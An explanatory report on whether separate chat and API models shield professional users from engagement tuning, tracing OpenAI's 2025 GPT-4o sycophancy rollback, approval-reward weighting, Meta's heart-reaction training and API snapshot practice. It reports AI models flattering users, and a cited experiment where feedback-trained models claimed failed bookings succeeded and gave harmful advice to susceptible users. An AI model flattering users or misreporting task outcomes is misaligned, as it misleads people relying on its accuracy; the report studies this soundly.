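# Separate chat and API models, and model routers, as a barrier between engagement tuning and professional use

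## What separate chat and API models are, and what they would have to separate

Companies that develop large language models sell them in two main forms. People use chat products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, directly, while other companies' software sends text to a model and receives an answer through an application programming interface (API). The chat and API models often differ even when they share a name, and some chat products use several models.

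OpenAI did all of this at once when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. ChatGPT users saw one product, but it consisted of a fast model that answered most questions, a slower reasoning model that worked through intermediate steps before it answered, and a *router*, a component that decides which model answers each query. Developers who requested gpt-5 through the API always got the reasoning model. They could buy the fast model at the same price under the name gpt-5-chat-latest. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), turning gpt-5's reasoning down to the minimum ran a different model from ChatGPT's fast one, "better tuned for developers".

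A *chat variant* is a model that a developer tunes for its consumer chat product and serves there, whether or not it also sells that model to other companies. An *API variant* is the model the developer recommends for software built on its API. At the GPT-5 launch, the fast model was the chat variant and the reasoning model was the API variant. But ChatGPT also used the reasoning model for harder questions, so consumers were using the API variant every day, and any software developer could build on the chat variant.

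It matters which variant answers because how a model was trained affects what it says. The worry is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's own interests. For example, a purchasing manager drafts a clause on late delivery, pastes the contract into an AI reviewer and remarks that the clause looks solid, but it caps the supplier's liability at one week's fees. A competent reviewer would point out the cap, while a sycophantic one would agree that the clause is solid and perhaps tidy the wording. The manager is pleased with the sycophantic answer and presses the thumbs-up button if there is one. The cap only starts to matter when a shipment is two months late, after the time when anyone would rate the answer.

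Legal work is an ordinary use of chat models. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025) lists contracts among the documents GPT-5.2 could handle, and OpenAI has included legal prompts in its tests of chat variants.

A buyer of professional software might reply that the thumbs-up button belongs to the consumer product and that the contract reviewer runs on a different model. This is the *insulation* claim, that engagement tuning of a consumer product leaves the models used for professional work unchanged. OpenAI did not promise this in its GPT-5 launch post. The claim is an inference from the product line, and whether it is sound depends on how the models are made.

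### From base model to served product

Every variant starts as a *base model*. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. What it learns is stored in its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A base model can continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

*Post-training* gives a model its behaviour. OpenAI described its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. First, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, a *reward signal* scores each response, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less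 likely. OpenAI combines many reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour.

A toy calculation shows how much the weighting can do. Suppose only two signals exist, correctness and user approval, and their scores simply add. The honest answer about the liability cap scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.3 for approval, and the flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80% of the total, honesty wins by 0.86 to 0.74. At 50% the flattering answer wins, 0.80 to 0.65. Neither answer has changed, and no one has decided to reward flattery. (The numbers are invented. OpenAI has described the ingredients of its mix, not the proportions.)

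The developer then tests a candidate model on fixed sets of prompts, has in-house experts try it, and runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. If the model passes, the developer deploys it with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. OpenAI repeats this process as it updates ChatGPT's models. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, it released five major updates to that model, each with new post-training.

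User reactions can enter at more than one of these steps, and they come in two kinds that are easily confused. An *approval signal* is evidence that a user liked a response, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. A *usage metric* measures how much people use the product, such as daily active users or return visits. OpenAI looked at both in its A/B tests, tracking thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, and usage patterns. A thumbs-up is easy to convert into a training reward because it applies to one particular answer. Since a return visit days later isn't tied to any particular answer, it is better suited to choosing between finished candidate models than to scoring single responses.

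A developer can tune a model on approval without tuning it on usage, and vice versa. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback helped shape its models, and concedes that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. These statements concern approval and do not establish that anyone trained a model to maximise daily users. Approval and usage can still move together. Platformer reported that OpenAI's fix for the sycophancy also lowered engagement. A change in usage after a change in training is therefore weak evidence about what the training aimed at. Here, *engagement tuning* means training, selecting or routing models using evidence of either approval or usage.

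### Where two variants can divide

The earliest point at which a developer can separate two variants is the base model. Variants with different base models share little beyond whatever training data and methods the developer reuses. OpenAI did not say in its launch post whether GPT-5's fast and reasoning models shared a base model.

The clearest recent example of a split is in post-training. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, a model for everyday professional work, in its API, in its coding product Codex and in ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI describes as an agent for longer, more involved tasks. Six days later it released a second version in ChatGPT's Chat tab. This version was built on GPT-6.2 Sol and optimised for everyday conversation, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026), while the models in Work and Codex did not change.

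Tuning that OpenAI applied to the chat version after the fork cannot affect GPT-6.2 Sol, but whatever went into Sol before the fork is in both. That includes any *disposition*, a tendency in behaviour that persists across prompts and settings. A model that flatters users about contracts, code and medical questions alike has a disposition, whereas one flattering remark about a contract may be an accident. For insulation to fail, a disposition would have to cross from one variant to another.

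A system prompt separates chat and API models much less deeply, because it doesn't change the weights. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt late on a Sunday night in April 2025 to reduce its flattery, whereas replacing the model took about a day, starting on Monday. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later noted that system prompts affect output less than changes in post-training do. This is a problem for professional users because developers on the API write their own instructions. If a company restrained a bad disposition only through its chat product's system prompt, a developer who called the same weights without that prompt could get the disposition back.

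Routing also leaves the weights unchanged and only determines who gets which model. An API request specifies its model, so it bypasses ChatGPT's router. This matters because a developer can also train a router on user preferences. Routing can also change quickly. By December 2025, OpenAI had ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for users on its free and cheapest plans, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025).

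A model's name is a poor guide to which version someone is using. In August 2026, "GPT‑5.6 Sol" referred to both a version optimised for everyday chats and the unchanged version in Work and Codex. The chat version was available only in the Chat experience, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). In November, ChatGPT's model menu listed the chat version of GPT-6.2 Sol as "GPT-6.2", according to Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2*.

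A model name on the API is either a *snapshot* or a *moving alias*. A snapshot is a version of a model whose weights do not change after release, and its name usually includes a date. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* explains that snapshots let a developer "lock in a specific version of the model". A moving alias is a name that the model's developer repoints to newer snapshots over time. One example is chat-latest, the current API name for ChatGPT's chat variant. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four such updates between 24 June and 24 November 2026, and the last entry recommends the GPT-6.2 family for production software instead. Software that uses a moving alias receives each consumer update automatically. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI revised the tone of GPT-5.2's chat variant in ChatGPT and the API at the same time, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*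 (2026) noted.

### Three conditions for insulation

For separate models to protect the purchasing manager from a chat product's engagement tuning, three things have to be true.

1. The model that reviews the contract has different weights from the consumer model.
2. The consumer product's approval signals and usage metrics, and the outputs of models tuned on them, did not shape those weights.
3. The manager's contract actually reaches that model.

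Each can be tested in principle, but some are much easier to test than others. Developers often disclose the first, and the third can be checked in settings and request logs. Testing the second directly would require training records that outsiders do not normally see, so the evidence has to come from what developers publish, controlled experiments on how trained behaviour spreads, and comparisons of the variants' behaviour.

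Two models can have different weights and still share a training history, so the first condition can hold while the second fails. The two variants may fork after a training stage that already used thumbs-up data. Or they may fork before any such data is used, and the influence may arrive later through supervised fine-tuning. If "existing models" write some of the ideal responses, one of those models could be a chat variant that tends to agree with users. *Transfer* is the general term for a trained behaviour that appears outside the condition or model in which it was rewarded.

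Consumer data in the training set does not by itself break the second condition. The condition would be broken if users' approval, or their continued use of the product, helped decide which behaviour the training reinforced. OpenAI lists information from its users among the training data for the GPT-5 models. It also took conversations representative of real traffic, scored the models' responses for sycophancy, and used that score as a reward signal to reduce it. That training used material modelled on consumer traffic, but with the opposite aim to rewarding a thumbs-up.

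The second condition can also hold without the first. If a developer serves one model everywhere and never trains or selects it on approval or usage, the contract reviewer's model is free of engagement tuning even though there are no separate models. Once a developer does tune its consumer model for engagement, the second condition requires the first, because otherwise the professional user would be running the same weights that the tuning had changed.

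These conditions address one possible cause of sycophancy, engagement tuning in the chat product, but a model can also learn it elsewhere. A reviewer that meets every condition could still praise the weak clause because the people who rated answers for the API variant liked being agreed with, so sycophancy in an API variant does not show that it leaked from the consumer product. Failing a condition does not show that the model flatters either, since a reviewer that shares its weights with a chat product could still flag the cap if its developer had trained against flattery.

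The third condition could fail even if OpenAI had kept GPT-6.2 Sol entirely clear of consumer signals. A software vendor could still build its contract tool on chat-latest, or the manager could skip the vendor and paste the contract into ChatGPT on the company's Enterprise subscription. OpenAI began offering the chat version of GPT-6.2 to Business and Enterprise customers at the same time as to individual subscribers, and its *ChatGPT release notes* had already described the GPT-6 models in Work and Codex as separate from those in Chat. The manager in the Chat tab and a colleague in the Work tab would therefore be consulting different models about the same contract, on the same subscription.

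## How user approval and usage metrics shape a consumer chat model

Consumers' reactions reach the chat variant first. The fullest public record of how those reactions can change a model is OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI tests many small adjustments to ChatGPT's training process independently, combines them in one model, and then evaluates that model for launch. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback from users, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. In its post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

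The feedback change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Offline evaluations of the new model on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of the in-house experts who tried the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their more definite complaints were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged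 sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the good test results, despite the experts' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether users liked the model, and OpenAI had just trained the model on what users liked. A flattering model would do well in both the training and the test.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April, and began the rollback on Monday 28 April. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's personality block a release even when the A/B results look good.

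Some of the flattery may have come from the system prompt. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the fix. The earlier prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe, tone", and the later one contained an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the extracts are genuine, OpenAI was instructing the model to adapt to its users while also rewarding it for pleasing them. However, OpenAI mainly blamed training, and it still replaced the model after changing the prompt.

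The replacement was also somewhat sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that OpenAI went back to a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

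### How an approval reward changes the ranking of answers

In its simplest form, a combined reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is an answer's score on one signal, each w is that signal's weight, and training favours the answer with the higher total, R.

In an invented example, a purchasing manager says that a weak clause looks solid, and three signals score a candid reply and a flattering one. The primary signal, for accuracy, gives the candid reply 0.9 and the flattering reply 0.5. A style signal gives them 0.6 and 0.7, because the flattering reply reads more smoothly. An approval signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9.

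| Change to the reward | Weights (primary, style, approval) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 0 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Style weight doubled | 1, 2, 0 | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| Approval added | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| Both changes | 1, 2, 0.5 | 2.30 | 2.35 |

Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, so engineers who tested them separately would see no problem. Making both changes reverses the ranking. The primary signal, whose weight is 1 in every row, still gives the candid reply a 0.4-point lead, but style and approval together now give the flattering reply 0.45 points. Even with the style weight left at 1, the flattering reply wins once the approval weight exceeds 0.6. OpenAI's changes may have interacted in a similar way, but the company has not published the scores or weights needed to check this.

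*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suggests that a better measure of what users like would not solve the problem of sycophancy. It assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and traces sycophancy to the preferences themselves rather than to errors in modelling them. More thumbs-up data would give OpenAI a better estimate of what users like, which includes being agreed with.

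The same analysis describes a direct remedy: detect agreement and subtract a penalty for it. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.1 on the flattering reply would put the candid one back ahead, 2.30 to 2.25. This requires a reliable detector, and the harder question is whether the penalty also reduces some of the benefits of training on preferences. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman of another difficulty, that a developer who trains a model not to flatter may instead teach it to avoid only obvious flattery.

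Meta has published actual weights. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a *reward model*, a second model that predicts a score, to estimate how likely a reply was to receive a heart. Then they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. (Each reward applied to its own set of prompts, so this was a mixture of training tasks rather than a literal sum for every reply.)

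In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version without the heart reward, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Helpfulness scores in offline tests fell as the weight rose, and safety scores fell in both heart-trained versions. The smaller weight reduced helpfulness only slightly, and Han and colleagues judged it a healthy balance. The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. Too much of this training produced a model that ended its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts but don't help users.

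The hearts came from a small and unrepresentative set of conversations. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one, mostly in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. People often used a heart to end a chat warmly. They rarely gave hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave correct refusals lower scores. People in these conversations are unlikely to be checking a liability cap, but training on their clicks changes the same weights the model would use to answer a question about one.

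### Choosing a model by its A/B results

User reactions can also shape a chat model after training. Suppose a developer trains several candidates without an approval reward, and one happens to be more effusive than the rest. If users prefer it in an A/B test and the developer releases it for that reason, the product is more effusive because of users' approval.

This requires candidates that differ in how much people like them, and Meta's data suggest that they do. Han and colleagues took ten versions of Meta's chat model, none trained directly for hearts, and used the heart-predicting model to score their replies to 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts from real users. They therefore proposed using the predicted score to block any release that would earn fewer hearts, but advised combining it with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety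 because the score mainly captures positive tone.

In April 2025 OpenAI appears to have used both routes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes and narrowed them to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One of these, called HH internally, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees, whom the Times did not name, said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH as the April update. The new thumbs reward may therefore have made the model more agreeable, and the A/B test results then helped OpenAI choose it over the other versions.

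Selection is less precise than training because a developer can only choose among the candidates it has, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the weights over thousands of steps (about 10,000 in Meta's experiment). But the effects of selection can accumulate if engineers start the next round from the winning recipe. Selection is also harder to detect from outside. A developer could truthfully say that it never trains on thumbs-up data while releasing whichever model collects the most thumbs-ups, so a statement about training data is not enough to show that a model is free of engagement tuning.

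### How OpenAI weighed usage

The dispute over OpenAI's motives is mostly about usage metrics, since the company admits to training on approval. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared more about whether people left having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign it had worked. It also said the company tracked whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was useful.

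These statements are compatible. People could spend fewer minutes using a tool that answers quickly and well, but return to it more often. Return visits are still a usage metric, though, and people return for many reasons. For example, a person may bring back another contract because they enjoyed being told that the last one was excellent.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, and that this was controversial within the company. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, also said that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return, and the company described its aim as "healthy engagement".

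The accounts of what happened inside the company depend more on unnamed people. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH "off", and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI, less specifically, said testers had a vague sense that something was wrong. If the employees are right, some people at OpenAI had identified the problem before launch.

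The pressure returned after OpenAI made its default model less agreeable. Some users complained that GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o, was cold. In October 2025, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A faster or more reliable product could also achieve that increase.

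A second investigation, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), tied usage more closely to training. The Wall Street Journal published it, and Low (2025) republished it as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. The article quotes a December 2025 memo in which Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He gave a top place on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer, as an example of what this should achieve.

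Its account of OpenAI's earlier use of those signals came from unnamed people who had worked on the models. They said ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the users' choices, a method known internally as "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena. One person described the effect on daily active users as a "wow" bump. Others said some staff had warned early on that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

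These claims complicate OpenAI's account of a new signal going wrong in April 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogged about the post-mortem, was surprised that this seemed to be the first time thumbs data had influenced the model in this way. If the Journal's sources are right, only that reward was new, and OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on another approval signal since before its launch. The model restored by the rollback would then also have had a lot of approval training.

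OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not carry too much weight, and that it balanced feedback against expert review and extensive testing. In its first statement on the rollback, it had already said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That change would remove some of the reward for a pleasing but bad answer, since the manager's late shipment might eventually count against the reviewer if someone connected it to the review.

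The public statements and the two investigations are strong evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on user approval. Its A/B tests also measured usage patterns, but the claim that return visits helped HH win comes only from the four unnamed employees. Neither investigation describes OpenAI rewarding individual answers during training because the user came back the next day. Han and colleagues found this difficult at Meta, where long-term signals such as retention were much harder to model than hearts.

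Han and colleagues compared new users' heart and thumbs-up clicks with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, while the same increase for thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. This correlation does not show that warmer replies kept users active, but it does show why a company might see approval as a convenient stand-in for retention. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly for that reason.

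### What controlled experiments found

OpenAI changed several things at once in April 2025, so the effect of user feedback can't be isolated from that incident. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tested that effect separately a few months earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, which rated its replies. They trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until user satisfaction stopped rising.

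The conversations covered four kinds of use: therapy-like talk, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model came to encourage drug use or violence when a user wanted encouragement. In the booking task, which is closer to professional work, the booking tool failed, users could not see the failure, and they gave poor ratings when the model admitted it. After training, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The same could happen in any task whose result the user can't check right away, such as a contract review.

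In one version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users would reward harmful answers. The model learned to identify these users from cues about their character and gave them harmful advice, while behaving normally with everyone else. This danger is specific to feedback from users. When paid annotators rate answers, the model usually has no information about the person rating it, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general. A chat product with memory gives the model far more information about each user.

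Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks mostly missed the change. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and with 2% susceptible users the differences disappeared. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the filtering led the model to stop lying about the booking and steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

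No real people took part in the experiment, and Williams and colleagues acknowledged that their feedback was unrealistic for some settings. They found the same pattern with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model. The experiment shows that approval training can produce these behaviours, but it doesn't measure how often commercial training does. OpenAI's mix of reward signals and its pre-launch checks are much more elaborate than those in the experiment, although its offline tests also looked fine in April 2025.

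Whether approval training harms a few users or all of them may depend on what information the model has about each user. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduced a similar targeting of susceptible users and contrasted it with training in which the model has no information about what each user wants. In theory, a model that can't tell users apart learns to give answers that suit an average of them. The second case may be worse for professionals. A manager who wants blunt criticism, but whose messages don't reveal it, would get answers tuned partly to people who want reassurance.

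Meta's model trained on heart reactions became warmer in tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how warmth can harm a model's answers. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer while keeping their meaning and factual content. Then they fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, using supervised training with no reward signal. The models ranged from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

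The warm models made more factual mistakes. On questions without emotional content, their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, after controlling for differences between models and tasks. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

| Task | Increase in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
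| Conspiracy theories and disinformation (MASK Disinformation) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The gap grew when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, as in the purchasing manager's case. The warm models then made 11 points more errors than the originals. In a separate comparison, adding a mention of sadness widened the gap from 7.43 to 11.9 points. Many people who send a contract for review say what they already think of it, but few mention being sad.

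Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style of the new data, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Shorter answers explained little of the difference. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm, but in the same direction.

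Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment supports the second half of a possible chain, in which people reward a warm tone and warmth then leads to errors. It did not use user approval. Meta's experiment supports the first half, but in a different model. Developers might be able to break the chain by rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or by training on examples of friendly disagreement, but Ibrahim and colleagues tested neither.

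A company choosing a model from its benchmark scores might not notice the damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a school mathematics test, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests at rates similar to the originals.

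## How developers have divided chat and API models

A change to ChatGPT affects contract-review software built on OpenAI's API only if the software calls the changed model or one descended from it. In August 2024, OpenAI let developers choose whether to receive such changes. On 6 August it released gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o. On 15 August it added chatgpt-4o-latest, which its changelog described as a "dynamic model" that would point to whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using.

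OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT's model three days before the chatgpt-4o-latest alias appeared. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version in experiments and qualitative feedback, though the company could not yet say in detail how its answers differed. The first model that developers got through the alias was therefore probably one that OpenAI had released partly because consumers liked it.

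OpenAI did not develop the dated snapshots in isolation from ChatGPT either. On 20 November 2024 it updated GPT-4o for paying ChatGPT users, promising more natural and "audience-aware" writing, and released gpt-4o-2024-11-20 in the API. The shared date suggests that the two models were closely related, though OpenAI did not say they were identical. In March 2025 it put that month's ChatGPT update into chatgpt-4o-latest immediately and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated API model "in the coming weeks". No later dated version of the main GPT-4o model appears in OpenAI's changelog or its lists of retired models, so the plan seems to have lapsed.

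### From GPT-4.1 to the Codex models

In April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in the API but not in ChatGPT. The model was better at coding and following instructions, and it accepted up to a million tokens (pieces of text) of input. A month later OpenAI added it to ChatGPT for paying users, "by popular demand". This gave consumers access to a developer model but could not change the snapshot that developers were already using.

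OpenAI widened the division when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, using the name gpt-5 for the developer model and gpt-5-chat-latest for ChatGPT's fast model. It had trained gpt-5 on real coding tasks with early testers at startups and larger firms. In internal tests, people preferred gpt-5's web interfaces to those of o3, an earlier reasoning model, 70% of the time. Human preference is an imperfect guide here too, but at least the testers were judging websites rather than how a conversation made them feel.

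OpenAI then released a separate chat alias with each of the next three versions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each had a general model and a chat model in the API. GPT-5.3 had no general version in the API, only gpt-5.3-codex for programming and gpt-5.3-chat-latest for conversation.

Developers using these aliases received some of ChatGPT's changes in tone. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant, ChatGPT's fast model, more conversational by editing its system prompt, a change API customers would not have received. The February revision did reach them, because OpenAI repointed gpt-5.2-chat-latest to the revised model.

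In March, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.3 Instant that less often ended answers with teasers such as "You'll never believe…". The same day, it repointed gpt-5.3-chat-latest to ChatGPT's newest model, 13 days after introducing the alias. Software built on the alias would have had the teasers and then lost most of them without its developer changing anything. OpenAI did not explain in its release notes where the teasers came from. Training on usage would be expected to produce such lines, because they tempt the reader to send another message, but a model could also pick up the habit from its training text or from raters who liked offers of further help.

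OpenAI's coding models were at first more separate from its consumer product. OpenAI introduced gpt-5-codex in September 2025 for Codex and similar tools, recommended GPT-5 for anything other than coding, and did not offer gpt-5-codex in ChatGPT. That separation lasted less than six months. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model to combine the methods and systems used to train the two lines, which OpenAI called the "Codex + GPT-5 training stacks". A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which incorporated that model's coding abilities, in both ChatGPT and the API.

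| API name | Purpose | Fixed or moving | API shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | General use | Fixed | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | General use | Fixed | 14 January 2027 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | ChatGPT's current GPT-4o | Moving | 17 February 2026 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Coding and instruction following | Fixed | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | Reasoning, coding and tool use | Fixed | 11 December 2026 |
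| gpt-5-chat-latest, gpt-5.1-chat-latest | ChatGPT's non-reasoning models | Moving | 23 July 2026 |
| gpt-5.2-chat-latest, gpt-5.3-chat-latest | ChatGPT's non-reasoning models | Moving | 10 August 2026 |
| gpt-5-codex, the gpt-5.1-codex models, gpt-5.2-codex | Coding agents | Undated name; no repointing listed | 23 July 2026 |
| gpt-5.3-codex | Coding agents | Undated name; no repointing listed | 1 April 2027 |
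| chat-latest | ChatGPT's current chat model | Moving | None announced by 10 November 2026 |

When OpenAI introduced the chat-latest alias on 5 May 2026, it recommended GPT-5.5 "for production API usage" in its changelog and invited developers to use the alias to test improvements to chat. OpenAI gave no reason for the recommendation, and the entry does not mention sycophancy. The need for stability would be enough to justify it, because OpenAI changed the model behind chat-latest five times by 24 November, or about once every six weeks.

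A developer can't avoid those changes by choosing an older version of the alias. In an earlier copy of OpenAI's page for chat-latest, the snapshots section lists only chat-latest.

Chat models may still perform well on professional subjects despite the recommendation. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization* reports OpenAI's internal results for GPT-5.5 Instant, the first model behind chat-latest. The model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in medicine, law and finance. Fewer invented facts would help in a contract reviewer, but the test compared two chat models and did not measure whether either would agree with a manager's mistaken opinion.

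### The case for pinning a snapshot

The best argument that separate API models insulate professional use from engagement tuning is that a fixed model cannot change when ChatGPT does. Suppose the vendor of a contract tool tests gpt-4o-2024-11-20 on 200 contracts with known flaws, tells the model each time that the contract looks fine, and counts how often it still points out the flaw. If the vendor pins its software to that snapshot, later thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users cannot alter the weights it tested. If the vendor instead uses an alias that moves to newer models, the test result might be out of date while the vendor is still using it to sell the tool.

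This argument is sound, but it covers only what happens after OpenAI freezes the weights. If the unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal are right that OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on users' choices between answers before its launch, every GPT-4o snapshot may contain some approval training. Pinning a snapshot would have kept out the April 2025 update, but not any earlier approval training. The vendor's test would still be useful because it measures the model's behaviour whatever the cause, while choosing a snapshot without testing it offers much less protection.

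The systems around a model can also change while its name stays the same. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in how it encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. Earlier that year it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in the API and said the weights were unchanged. Neither change was related to engagement. Because such changes happen, a vendor who sees different output from the same model name can't assume that OpenAI has retrained the model.

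A pinned model also remains available only until its developer retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and at least three months' notice for specialised variants, which include the chat and Codex models. Models with "preview" in their names may get as little as two weeks' notice. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods.

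OpenAI's notice periods have not always matched its categories. The chat aliases got about three months' notice, as promised, and the GPT-5 snapshot is getting six. But gpt-5.3-codex, which OpenAI names as an example of a specialised variant, is also getting six months, while the remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 are getting three. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut these older models down on 14 January 2027, and its list of shutdowns includes no safety or compliance reason. A vendor that chose GPT-4.1 because general models come with longer notice would have half the time it had planned for.

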